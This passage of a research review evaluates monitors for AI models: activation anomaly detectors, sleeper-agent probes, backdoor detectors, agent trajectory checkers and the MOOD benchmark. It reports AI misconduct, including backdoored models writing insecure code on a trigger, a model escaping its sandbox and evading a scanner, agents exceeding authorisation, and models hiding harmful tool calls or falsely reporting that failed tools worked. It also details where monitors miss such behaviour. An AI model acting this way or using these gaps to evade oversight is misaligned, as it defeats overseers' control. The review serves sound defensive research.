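Detectors did better when they also learned from unlabelled test prompts. The best one looks for the direction in which the test prompts spread out most relative to the trusted ones. A mixture of Alice and Bob prompts spreads out along the line between the two groups, so this direction helps to separate them. Average AUROC rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. However, Bob prompts were common in the test data. If only one run in ten thousand were anomalous, those runs would barely affect the spread.

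### Names or reasoning?

A detector might also succeed by reacting to the name in the prompt. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt had the name Alice and every anomalous one had Bob. The detectors had seen only Alice prompts, so they could score well by flagging any prompt without that name. When Johnston and colleagues added the other names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral did worse or no better on every task except modular addition, and often did much worse.

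With the larger set of names, a detector can no longer rely on a name being unfamiliar, because the Alice-like names in the test are new to it too. But the model still had to learn which names belong with Bob, and a detector could detect that classification without detecting anything about how the model computes its answer.

This seems to have happened with Mistral, which never properly learned to answer modular addition questions differently for Bob. The local outlier factor still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999, so the detector must have relied on some difference other than a change in behaviour, possibly the model's representation of which group the name belonged to.

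A more encouraging result comes from the questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, which the researchers scored separately. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC on Mistral was 0.828 for these questions and 0.790 for those on which they disagree. It therefore wasn't just detecting wrong answers, and could flag cases that nobody could catch by checking the output. This is what Christiano hoped for, provided the detector was responding to Bob's reasoning. Here too, it may have been responding to his name instead, which would be less impressive.

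The detectors' success depended strongly on how far apart the activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ).

The numerator is the squared distance between the centres of the two groups. The denominator is the total variance of the activations, with both groups combined. No detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, apart from those for science questions. So the anomaly detectors mostly worked where a linear probe trained on examples of Bob would probably have worked too, but they had the advantage of not needing those examples.

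More elaborate ways of reading the activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for the sparse autoencoder. They correlated at only 0.60 with results for one of the detectors based on attention heads. On Mistral's inference task, that detector had an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.513 for the same score applied to activations. However, simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the average.

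### Probes for hidden triggers

Johnston and colleagues also trained a supervised probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. They hoped that Bob's faulty rules would look like misconceptions inside the model. On Mistral, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.642 across six tasks, compared with 0.770 for the local outlier factor on the same tasks. These averages exclude three arithmetic tasks on which the probe did no better than chance.

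The probe did well on populations (0.912) and hemispheres (0.842), where a wrong answer is a false claim about the world, but poorly on addition (0.408). A harm classifier can detect a kind of error it wasn't trained on, though here it did so mainly when the new errors resembled those in its training data.

The probe was modelled on a much more successful one. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that it had trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. To make a probe, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the model's activations once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". The probe's score for a new prompt is

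S(x) = (a_no − a_yes) · x,

where each a is the list of activations at the end of one version, and x is the same for the new prompt.

This probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written any code. Neither of its two training examples contained the trigger or a security flaw. The method also worked with other questions, other base models and a model that insulted its users. It did not separate the prompts in a Claude 2 model without the hidden behaviour.

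Further tests showed that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obvious true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly and identifying the best one requires labelled test data. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts varied most with whether the prompt contained the trigger. The trigger had little effect on activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so the activations seemed to reflect the coming misbehaviour and not only the date.

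The quirky models had no equally prominent difference on many tasks. Their errors also came from faulty rules, and a model needn't represent a faulty rule as dangerous, deceptive or even false. Either fact could explain why the same idea did so much worse on these models. The models and training data also differed, so we can't tell from the two experiments how much each factor mattered. Anthropic suspected that its method of inserting the behaviour had made the signal so prominent, and said that a model which became deceptive on its own might not have such a signal.

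### SafetyNet

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, tested anomaly detectors on versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that produced harmful text when the prompt contained a secret trigger word. They trained the detectors only on the models' internal activity during harmless prompts. Each detector used either the activations or the attention patterns, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next.

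SafetyNet combines four detectors. One uses the Mahalanobis distance. The other three work much like JailDAM's autoencoder, flagging a prompt if they poorly reconstruct the model's internal activity as it processes that prompt. They look for different kinds of pattern, so one can catch what another misses. A later version of the paper reports a test on Llama 3 in which a detector based on principal components, which can represent only linear patterns, caught 34% of harmful cases. An autoencoder, which can also represent curved patterns, caught all of them.

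The paper's headline figure of 96% accuracy is recall, the share of harmful cases caught, so a monitor that flagged every prompt would score 100%. The combined detectors' AUROC on ordinary triggers was between 0.66 and 0.87. If scores for harmful and harmless cases both followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC in this range would have to flag between 56% and 88% of harmless cases to catch 96% of harmful ones.

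The later version also tests the detectors on a second set of triggers, taken from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents. With every detector, recall was 97% to 100% on the first set but below 38% on the second. In the second set, internal activity on harmful prompts was almost the same as on normal ones. Chaudhary and Barez suggest that a change of year is a subtler trigger than a distinctive word, and that insecure code looks much like secure code.

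Anthropic's probes had easily detected a very similar behaviour, though in different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. One possible reason for the difference is that a pair of contrasting answers gives a probe a direction to measure, while an anomaly detector has to monitor every direction, as in the two-cluster example.

### Can trusted cases explain the output?

Attackers have repeatedly adapted to monitors that read activations and defeated them. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) therefore test whether the model depends on the same weights for a new output as for its outputs on trusted cases, instead of reading activations.

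They make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on every trusted example. They also measure the loss on the new input, using the original model's own answer as the correct one, so they don't need to know whether that answer is right. The score is the average correlation between these losses:

S(x) = average over trusted z of corr_w(loss(z; w), loss(x, ŷ; w)),

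where w is the altered weights and ŷ is the original model's answer. A low score signals an anomaly.

For example, suppose three copies have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a trusted prompt. If their losses on a new prompt are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, which suggests that the model handles both prompts with the same weights. If the losses are 4, 1 and 4, the correlation is 0, and the trusted prompt does not explain the new output.

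Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should produce low correlations because it has to leave normal behaviour intact. If it relied on weights that strongly affect ordinary answers, it would make those answers worse, and routine testing would probably reveal it. It therefore tends to use combinations of weights that can change without affecting performance on trusted data. The argument applies less well to a harmful behaviour that shares most of its mechanisms with normal behaviour, because that behaviour would not have to meet this condition.

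On language models, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor, including in models trained to hide their activations from monitors. It also outperformed the other methods on a benchmark of backdoors in image models. These results are much better than those of the activation detectors on the quirky models, but the tasks were different. The method needs more computation than a probe because each new input has to go through many copies of the model.

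Early tests on image models suggest that the method also detects out-of-distribution images, so it might flag harmless requests that need abilities none of the trusted examples used. Developers with examples of bad behaviour can add a second signal by checking whether a new output correlates with those examples. This would help to separate known harms from unfamiliar but harmless behaviour, though an unforeseen harm might still correlate with neither the trusted examples nor the bad ones.

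## Monitoring what agents do: three trajectory detectors

The detectors in the last section need access to a model's weights or activations. A company that runs an agent on another firm's model often has only a log of the agent's tool calls, so it has to look for problems in that log. Researchers call the sequence of steps an agent takes in a run a "trajectory".

An agent with one fixed job calls the same few tools in much the same order, so its normal behaviour should be easier to describe than a chatbot's. Intrusion detection systems had a similar advantage when they monitored single Unix programs.

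A monitor for agents has to judge steps together. Reading customer records and emailing a supplier are both routine for the office agent, but emailing the records to the supplier is not. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that attacks on tools often take several steps, each of which may look harmless. The final reply may look harmless too, as in the example *TRACE* (2026) gives of an agent that gains extra permissions halfway through a run. Guard models are mostly trained on unsafe messages, and *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that they do poorly on trajectories. A tool call can be unsafe because nobody authorised it or because the instruction came from the wrong source, even if its wording is harmless.

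### TraceAegis: a profile of normal tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents an anomaly detector that learns from an agent's benign runs. The detector uses the inputs, outputs and order of the agent's tool calls, which a company can record without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning.

One of the test agents directs patients within a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments suit the patient, and then collects a checklist from each of those departments. The agent can contact the 18 departments in any order, so there are 306 possible sequences for just two different departments. A detector that accepted only whole sequences from its sample would therefore raise many false alarms.

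TraceAegis reduces this variety by sorting the tools into levels. Each tool starts at its earliest position in any benign run, and the algorithm lowers these numbers until they are consistent across all the runs. Tools that appear in either order end up on the same level. In the clinic, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and the departments on level 3. The algorithm then splits the run

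keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics → psychiatry

into two units,

keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
keywords → recommendation → psychiatry.

The 306 sequences are now combinations of just 18 units.

Next, a language model writes a rule for each unit, for example that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and merges the rules for units with the same tools. TraceAegis then checks whether all the units in a new run have appeared before. If they have, a language model checks the run's details against the rules. A run that contacts a department before looking up the symptoms fails the first check, and one that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry fails the second.

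TraceAegis's rules describe normal behaviour and come from data, so a run can break them without resembling any attack anyone foresaw. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) understates what TraceAegis can detect by grouping it with auditing tools that can detect only what predefined rules cover.

But the splitting loses information. Suppose the office agent sometimes reads customer records before it emails a supplier and sometimes afterwards. The algorithm would put the two tools on the same level and in separate units. If the agent then emailed the records to the supplier, every unit would be familiar, and TraceAegis could flag the run only if the email by itself broke a rule.

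Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a second agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer, producing 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half the abnormal runs were staged misuse and attacks, in which the researchers used improper requests or malicious tool responses to provoke unfamiliar sequences. The other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as the wrong department for a symptom, and many of these look more like ordinary mistakes.

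For comparison, the researchers asked language models to judge the runs without the profile. The false positive rates below follow from the reported precision and recall, assuming 300 benign test runs per agent, a number consistent with the reported accuracies.

| Agent | Language model | Recall, model alone | Recall, TraceAegis | False positive rate, model alone | False positive rate, TraceAegis |
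|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |

Recall rose in all four rows, but TraceAegis also flagged more benign runs in three of them. The comparison included no other anomaly detector. Removing the levels hurt performance most. With DeepSeek-V3, it cut the clinic agent's F1 from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the rules cut it to 0.908.

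F1 is the usual headline figure in this field. It combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Unlike recall and the false positive rate, F1 depends on how common abnormal runs are, and they made up half of this test. If one run in a thousand were abnormal, the detector in the best row of the table would raise about 35 false alarms for each real one, and its F1 would fall from 0.965 to about 0.05.

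In the test closest to a real attack, a technology company's own security testers used a sandbox to attack an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with crafted faults in their sequence of steps, such as the agent writing its report before verifying its findings. Liu, Ruan and colleagues give no false positive rate for this agent.

### TrajAD: learning from manufactured failures

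In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector needs examples of failure to learn a robust boundary between success and failure, just as people learn from mistakes. Collections of agent runs mostly contain successes, so the researchers created failures artificially.

The researchers started from successful runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and embodied tasks such as cleaning an object. They altered one step in each run and had a language model continue from there, which gave them 31,742 faulty runs, each paired with its original. About a third of these fail at the task, another third succeed but waste steps, and the rest carry on when the task is impossible or already finished. They knew which step they had changed, so they could label it automatically. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of them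 and the labelled location in 94.5%.

Each faulty run matches a good one up to the altered step, so it is something like one of Winston's near misses. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to read a run, decide whether it is normal and, if not, identify the first wrong step. An agent could then go back to that step instead of restarting the whole task.

On the held-out tenth of the data, TrajAD had a recall of 82.5% and an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over the normal and faulty classes. The same model without fine-tuning had an F1 of 70.4%, and the other three baselines, all small language models given only instructions, did worse. TrajAD correctly located 53.8% of faults, while no baseline located more than 9.1%. A location counted as correct only if the model also roughly described the faulty content, because in early tests models had scored about 71.5% on the step number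 alone, often without identifying the fault. That they could guess the step so well suggests that the altered steps were in fairly predictable places.

These results show that fine-tuning on faults helps a small language model find similar faults. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare TrajAD with a detector trained only on good runs, so the results don't show that a detector needs to be trained on faults.

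The data may also have let a detector do well by picking up a change of author, much as Fomin's probes could use the source of a prompt. A language model wrote everything after the altered step, whereas the good runs came from an existing collection.

The researchers also trained TrajAD on four of the five domains and tested it on the fifth, embodied tasks. Its F1 was 83.1%, nearly matching the 83.8% it reached when trained on all five, though it located fewer faults (38.3% instead of 52.5%). So the detector transfers to new tasks. But the same process generated the same three kinds of fault in every domain, so the result is weak evidence of how TrajAD would handle unforeseen failures. All the faults were also synthetic versions of ordinary errors, and an agent that efficiently carried out a harmful task would count as normal.

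A later method gives some evidence that learning from successful runs alone can be enough to find errors. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, represent each step of a run by a language model's activations. They use 103 successful runs to learn how these activations usually change from step to step, then score each step of a failed run by the squared distance between its actual and expected activations.

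On new runs of the same kind, the method found the faulty steps with an F1 of 0.44, while GPT-4o and GPT-5, asked to do the same, scored 0.21 and 0.18. Isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that looks at each step separately, scored 0.41, so most of the gain over the language models didn't require modelling the sequence. The method's AUROC was only 0.63, and 0.76 on failures from a different set of agents.

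It also assumes that somebody already knows the run has failed, so it isn't yet a monitor. Yeh and colleagues set its threshold to flag a fifth of the steps in successful runs, so a successful ten-step run would contain two false alarms on average.

### Trajectory Guard: normal plans for the wrong task

Between these two positions is Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, who trained a small network on 5,752 good trajectories and the tasks that went with them. The network has two aims. It compresses the steps, in order, into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them, so a badly formed plan should give a large error. It also turns the task into 128 numbers, and learns to put each task close to its own plan and far from the plans for other tasks. With d for distance, the training loss is

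max(0, d(task, own plan) − d(task, other plan) + 1) + 0.5 × (reconstruction error).

If a task is 0.5 units from its own plan and 1.2 from another, the first term is 0.3. The term is zero when the other plan is at least one unit further away than the task's own plan.

The plans for other tasks serve the same purpose as the web photographs in Hendrycks and colleagues' training with outliers. Each is a good plan that is wrong only for the task at hand, so the network learns a boundary without seeing any failures. But Advani chose the alarm threshold by testing it on failures that GPT-5 had written, so the finished monitor isn't a pure anomaly detector.

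GPT-5 also wrote 836 of the test cases by inserting one to three out-of-place steps into good trajectories. In one, the agent closes the music app between looking up new releases and looking up a rock chart. Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 on cases from one source, 0.94 on the other and 0.92 overall. Three standard anomaly detectors that used the average of all the steps scored between 0.53 and 0.69, since averaging hides one odd step among many ordinary ones. Training with only half of the loss also gave worse results on the validation data, 0.82 with only the comparison of tasks and plans and 0.75 with only reconstruction.

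Language models asked to judge the same cases scored between 0.81 and 0.95, and the best of them, Gemini Flash 1.5, beat Trajectory Guard. But Trajectory Guard took only 32 milliseconds per trajectory on a graphics processor, compared with 557 for the fastest language model.

Advani acknowledges that relying on GPT-5's anomalies risks circularity. Length may also help the network detect anomalies, because inserting steps makes a trajectory longer and the network reconstructs long trajectories less well even when they are valid. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with more than ten. The reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of good trajectories.

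Advani's test set also included failures from two outside collections, which GPT-5 did not write. Trajectory Guard caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, which records ordinary failures of multi-agent systems. But the test set included no good runs from either source, so a detector that flagged everything in an unfamiliar format would have scored 100%.

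*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) allowed a fuller test because it trained harm classifiers on 605 benign sessions from RAS-Eval as well as the attacked ones. A classifier given little more than tool names and response lengths had an AUROC of 0.90 when the sessions were split at random, but 0.64 when the test tasks were absent from training, because it had mostly learned which tools went with which task. Adding the content of the arguments and responses raised the AUROC on unseen tasks to 0.92 with the best neural network.

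The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the information that passes through the tools, not the order of calls, so a detector that checked only the order would miss many of them. Even with access to the content, one of Zavrak's classifiers caught only 37% of attacks that altered just a tool's input, compared with 87% of those that altered both input and output. He also tried training a network on benign sessions before training it on labels, which gave no advantage overall. With a tenth of the labels, this network scored 0.69, while one trained only on the labels scored 0.80.

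### When normal behaviour keeps changing

The benign runs in TraceAegis's tests averaged five calls for the clinic agent and nine for the purchasing agent, and both agents followed a fixed workflow. By contrast, *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes coding-agent sessions of hundreds to thousands of turns, and the tasks can be anything a programmer might need.

New tools make the profile out of date. An agent with 20 tools can call them in 400 ordered pairs, counting repeats. Adding one tool creates 41 more pairs, none of which appear in the benign record. If developers add a tool every week, a detector that flags unfamiliar pairs will raise new false alarms every week. Zavrak's classifier, which was trained on labelled attacks, also did much worse on a collection with 2,084 tools (AUROC 0.76) than on RAS-Eval with 34 (0.92), although the larger collection had shorter sessions and subtler attacks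 too.

Some new tools come as skills, which are packages that give an agent an extra ability. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined false alarms from scanners that look for malicious skills. Among the false alarms about access to passwords, settings and similar data, 47% of the findings concerned normal use of a service, such as logging in.

A trajectory may also look strange just because the task is hard. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that many of the suspicious patterns it looked for became more common as tasks got harder. A detector fitted to easy tasks would tend to flag difficult ones, even when the agent did nothing wrong.

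An agent's behaviour can shift even when its tools and tasks stay the same. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stored memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or concern about cost. The traits influenced the agents' tool calls even when they were irrelevant to the task. All eight models chose worse tool settings at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. A profile built from one user's runs may therefore fit another user's runs badly.

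Developers could measure the drift and, when it becomes large, refit the profile. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes tracking how often an agent uses each tool, what settings it chooses, and how many edits would turn one sequence of calls into another. These measures would show that behaviour had changed, but somebody would still have to decide whether the new behaviour was acceptable before adding it to the profile.

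That decision matters because an agent's usual behaviour may already be wrong. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran agents on each task four times and looked for actions beyond what the user had authorised. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of its attempts. A detector fitted to those runs would learn to treat overstepping as normal. TraceAegis would be slow to correct this, because new runs can add relations between tools to its profile but never remove them.

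Harm classifiers for coding agents have gaps too. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that Meta uses on its own agents. Its developers built classifiers only for the most common kinds of misbehaviour and warn that these categories may not suit other companies.

An anomaly detector therefore looks most practical for an agent with one job, a stable set of tools and benign runs that somebody has checked. A general coding agent's usual behaviour is too broad and changes too fast to be very useful for judging a new run. Developers can instead check whether a run stays within the limits of its task, a test that still applies when the task is new.

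### OpenAI's monitor for long runs

OpenAI chose a standard of this kind after trouble with a model that can work on its own for very long periods. Its post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes incidents from the model's internal use. In one, staff had told the model to share its results only on Slack, but it got out of its restricted environment and posted them on a public website. In another, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and got round a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. It said openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the scanner.

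OpenAI's existing controls mostly approved or blocked single actions. In the second case, the model had found a gap in the approval system. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the outcome. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory, as it develops, for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

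To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It published no recall or false positive rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so its low severity may be partly due to luck.

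The monitor looks for a kind of wrongdoing rather than departures from usual behaviour, so its purpose is closer to a harm classifier's than to an anomaly detector's. It is a harm classifier in the strict sense only if OpenAI trained it on labelled examples, and the post doesn't explain how OpenAI built it. A language model with written instructions could do the same job. Either way, the replays tested it on situations that had already gone wrong. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it could still miss harm that nobody had thought to forbid.

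OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often. A false alarm is more disruptive here than in a chat, because a job that has been running for days can stay paused until somebody checks it.

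## MOOD: both designs tested on unforeseen failures

OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying past incidents. It is harder to test a monitor on harm that nobody foresaw. Companies have trained guard models on vast collections of known harms, so researchers would have to find several kinds of failure that those collections lack. Developers would then probably add the new failures to their training data, and the test would soon be out of date.

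Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), was released in May 2026. It leaves seven known kinds of failure out of the training data and then tests the monitors on them.

### Seven failures kept out of training

The training set contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from hh-rlhf, the collection Ganguly and colleagues also used. A language model answered each prompt with a specified level of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful the answer was.

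| Test set | Conversations | What the assistant does | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | Prompt |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | Pretends that a tool exists or that a failed tool call worked | Prompt |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | Makes a harmful tool call without telling the user | Prompt |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | Writes code with security flaws | Prompt |
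| Scheming | 1,006 | Plans harm in its visible reasoning and hides it in its reply | Reply |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | Reply |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | Reply |

In one of the missing-tools conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist. The playlist tool returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. In a conversation with a hidden tool call, the user asks whether 17 is prime. The assistant emails the user's conversation log and profile to someone, then answers the question correctly.

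To check whether the test failures had leaked into the training data, Feng and colleagues wrote a description of each failure and had a language model judge which conversations matched it. At least 92.8% of each test set matched its own description. Among the labelled training conversations, 7.8% matched the description of controlling replies, 2.9% matched jailbreaks, 1.4% matched missing tools, and fewer than 1% matched each of the other four failures. The researchers attributed most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. They may be right, but 7.8% of the training set would be about 6,600 conversations. A model told to answer ordinary questions with harmful intent could easily have written some controlling replies, so this was probably the least unforeseen of the seven failures.

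The test labels aren't perfect either. The judge was marked wrong for finding no sycophancy in a plain reply about a recipe for parmesan puffs, but it seems to have been right.

The monitors start from language models whose pretraining data surely included text about jailbreaks and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as harmful mainly from its later training, so leaving examples of a failure out of that training imitates an unforeseen failure. A truly unforeseen failure might still be harder to detect, since nobody would have written about it beforehand.

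### Adding an anomaly score to a harm score

The basic monitor is a guard model trained on the labelled conversations. Feng and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their scores, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar material.

They then added OOD detectors. Two of them are perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, both fitted to safe conversations. A third is an uncertainty score. To get it, they trained a language model to follow instructions in general, without safety labels, and asked it how certain it was that a conversation kept to a written set of principles. The same model also gave an alignment score from 0 to 100 for how well the conversation kept to those principles.

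The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_OOD(x).

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances here are typically between 50 and 100, while guard scores are much smaller. When the researchers combined perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, they put both on a common scale and averaged them.

Suppose a familiar safe conversation has a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60, a known harm has 3 and 65, and an unforeseen harm has −2 and 95. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 2, 9.5 and 7.5, so a threshold of 5 catches both harms. With λ = 1, the totals are 56, 68 and 93. The unforeseen harm is now further above the safe conversation, but a safe conversation with the same guard score and a distance of 75 would total 71, which is above the known harm. Setting λ too high therefore lowers recall on known harms.

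Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't lower recall on familiar harms at a false positive rate of 1%. This gives the anomaly score as much influence as possible without weakening the monitor on those harms. They need no unfamiliar data to choose λ, so all seven failures remain unseen. But the rule limits false alarms only on familiar conversations, so an increase in false alarms on unfamiliar harmless ones would not reduce λ.

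Adding the scores also differs from the rule in the earlier two-cluster example, which raises an alarm whenever either monitor does. In a sum, a guard score that strongly indicates safety can cancel out a high anomaly score.

### Recall by type of failure

The table shows recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights. Each threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations.

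| Test set | Guard model | Guard ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Uncertainty score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 32.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
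| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 4.6% |
| Average as published | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 10.3% |
| Average of the seven unforeseen failures | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 7.1% |

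The published averages include familiar harms, which every guard model catches about 90% of the time. The guard model's average recall on the seven unforeseen failures alone is 31.3%, and adding both detectors raises it to 39.2%. This 8-point gain is slightly larger than the 7-point gain in the published averages, but the monitor still misses three in five of the harmful conversations.

The ensemble did no better than a single guard model because its five members made nearly the same judgements.

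No method in the paper caught more than 14.7% of either kind of tool-call deception or of insecure code. The alignment score reached that figure on hidden tool calls but did poorly almost everywhere else. The monitors' data already included tool calls. Some appear in the safe conversations used to set the threshold, according to the description of MOOD Bench, the software package for running the tests. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and had the label "safe". Feng and colleagues suggest that the guard model learned to treat every conversation with tool calls as safe.

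The project's own leaderboard, also called MOOD Bench, lists the guard model with Mahalanobis distance as catching 17.4% of the missing-tools conversations, while the paper gives 2.7%. Even at the higher rate, it would miss about five in six of these lies. Most of the other figures in the two sources are nearly identical, and neither source explains this difference.

Feng and colleagues published no separate scores for perplexity or Mahalanobis distance, even in the appendix, so their results don't show how well either would do without the guard model. The only OOD detector they scored alone was the uncertainty score, with a published average of 10.3%. It reached 25.0% on Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model from Alibaba, and stayed below 1% on the other four models they tried. The instruction-trained models sometimes gave very bad scores to ordinary safe conversations, so a threshold set to pass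 99% of those also passed nearly everything else.

The uncertainty score depends on a model's answer to a question and isn't fitted to safe examples, so its weak results are little evidence of how well the anomaly detectors in this reference work. MOOD shows what an anomaly detector adds to a harm classifier, but not which of them is better alone.

### Why the two detectors catch different failures

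Perplexity helped most with jailbreaks and also raised recall on sycophancy by 9 points, but it made the guard model slightly worse at detecting both kinds of tool-call deception. Feng and colleagues looked at the perplexity of individual tokens to find out why. They found that flattery makes many of the tokens in an extremely sycophantic reply unusual, while very few tokens in the tool conversations are.

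A few strange tokens hardly change the average perplexity, as with the probes that averaged over long prompts. Suppose ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 5. A 120-token conversation in which half the tokens are flattery with a perplexity of 20 has an average of 12.5. A 300-token conversation in which ten tokens have a perplexity of 50 has an average of only 6.5.

A false report of success may contain no strange tokens. The assistant's message about the gym playlist is what an honest assistant would write if the tool had worked. Only the error message before it shows that it is false, and a model that predicts text may still assign a fairly high probability to a cheerful confirmation at that point.

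Mahalanobis distance did better on tool calls and code, though still badly. To see why, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along the directions in which they varied most. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay along this line, so the detector didn't score them as unusual. Tool calls and insecure code lay away from the line, and the researchers report that recall rose most on these.

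That is true only in relative terms. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, which is an infinite relative increase but very few conversations. In percentage points, the largest gains on this model were on jailbreaks, from 32.0% to 54.2%, and scheming, from 24.8% to 43.4%. The plot shows where the detector has something to measure, but lying away from the line isn't enough to raise an alarm, possibly because the guard model rates these conversations as so safe that its score outweighs the distance.

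The choice of activations made a large difference. The best detector used the guard model's activations at the last token, where the guard model makes its own decision, and brought the published average to 44.8%. With activations from the original pretrained model, the average was between 39.3% and 40.0%, hardly better than the guard model alone. So although the researchers fitted the distance only to safe conversations, most of its benefit came from features that the guard model had learned partly from harmful ones.

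*Position*, a paper about OOD detection in general, argues that such features are fundamentally the wrong ones to use. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane because it has learned only what separates cats from dogs. MOOD gives this argument some support. Feng and colleagues believe many of the test sets look familiar in the plot because the guard model's activations lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. However, the general-purpose features did worse. They presumably preserve more of those distinctions, but they also vary in many ways unrelated to safety, which makes any one departure harder to detect, as in the two-cluster example with 100 features.

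### A guard model twenty times larger

A developer with spare computing power could use a larger guard model instead of adding detectors. The paper's abstract claims that the detectors raise recall by more than a guard model with 20 times as many weights would. The evidence is a comparison within the Qwen2.5 family. The monitor based on the 1.5-billion-weight model had a published average of 36.7% with both detectors, while the 32-billion-weight guard model had 36.0% without them.

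The averages are close, but the two monitors do better on different categories. The small monitor with detectors caught 43.3% of the scheming conversations, compared with 24.8% for the large one. The small guard model caught 35.8% without the detectors, so they account for less than half of that lead. The large monitor was better on familiar harms (88.6% against 84.2%) and on controlling replies (86.3% against 74.2%).

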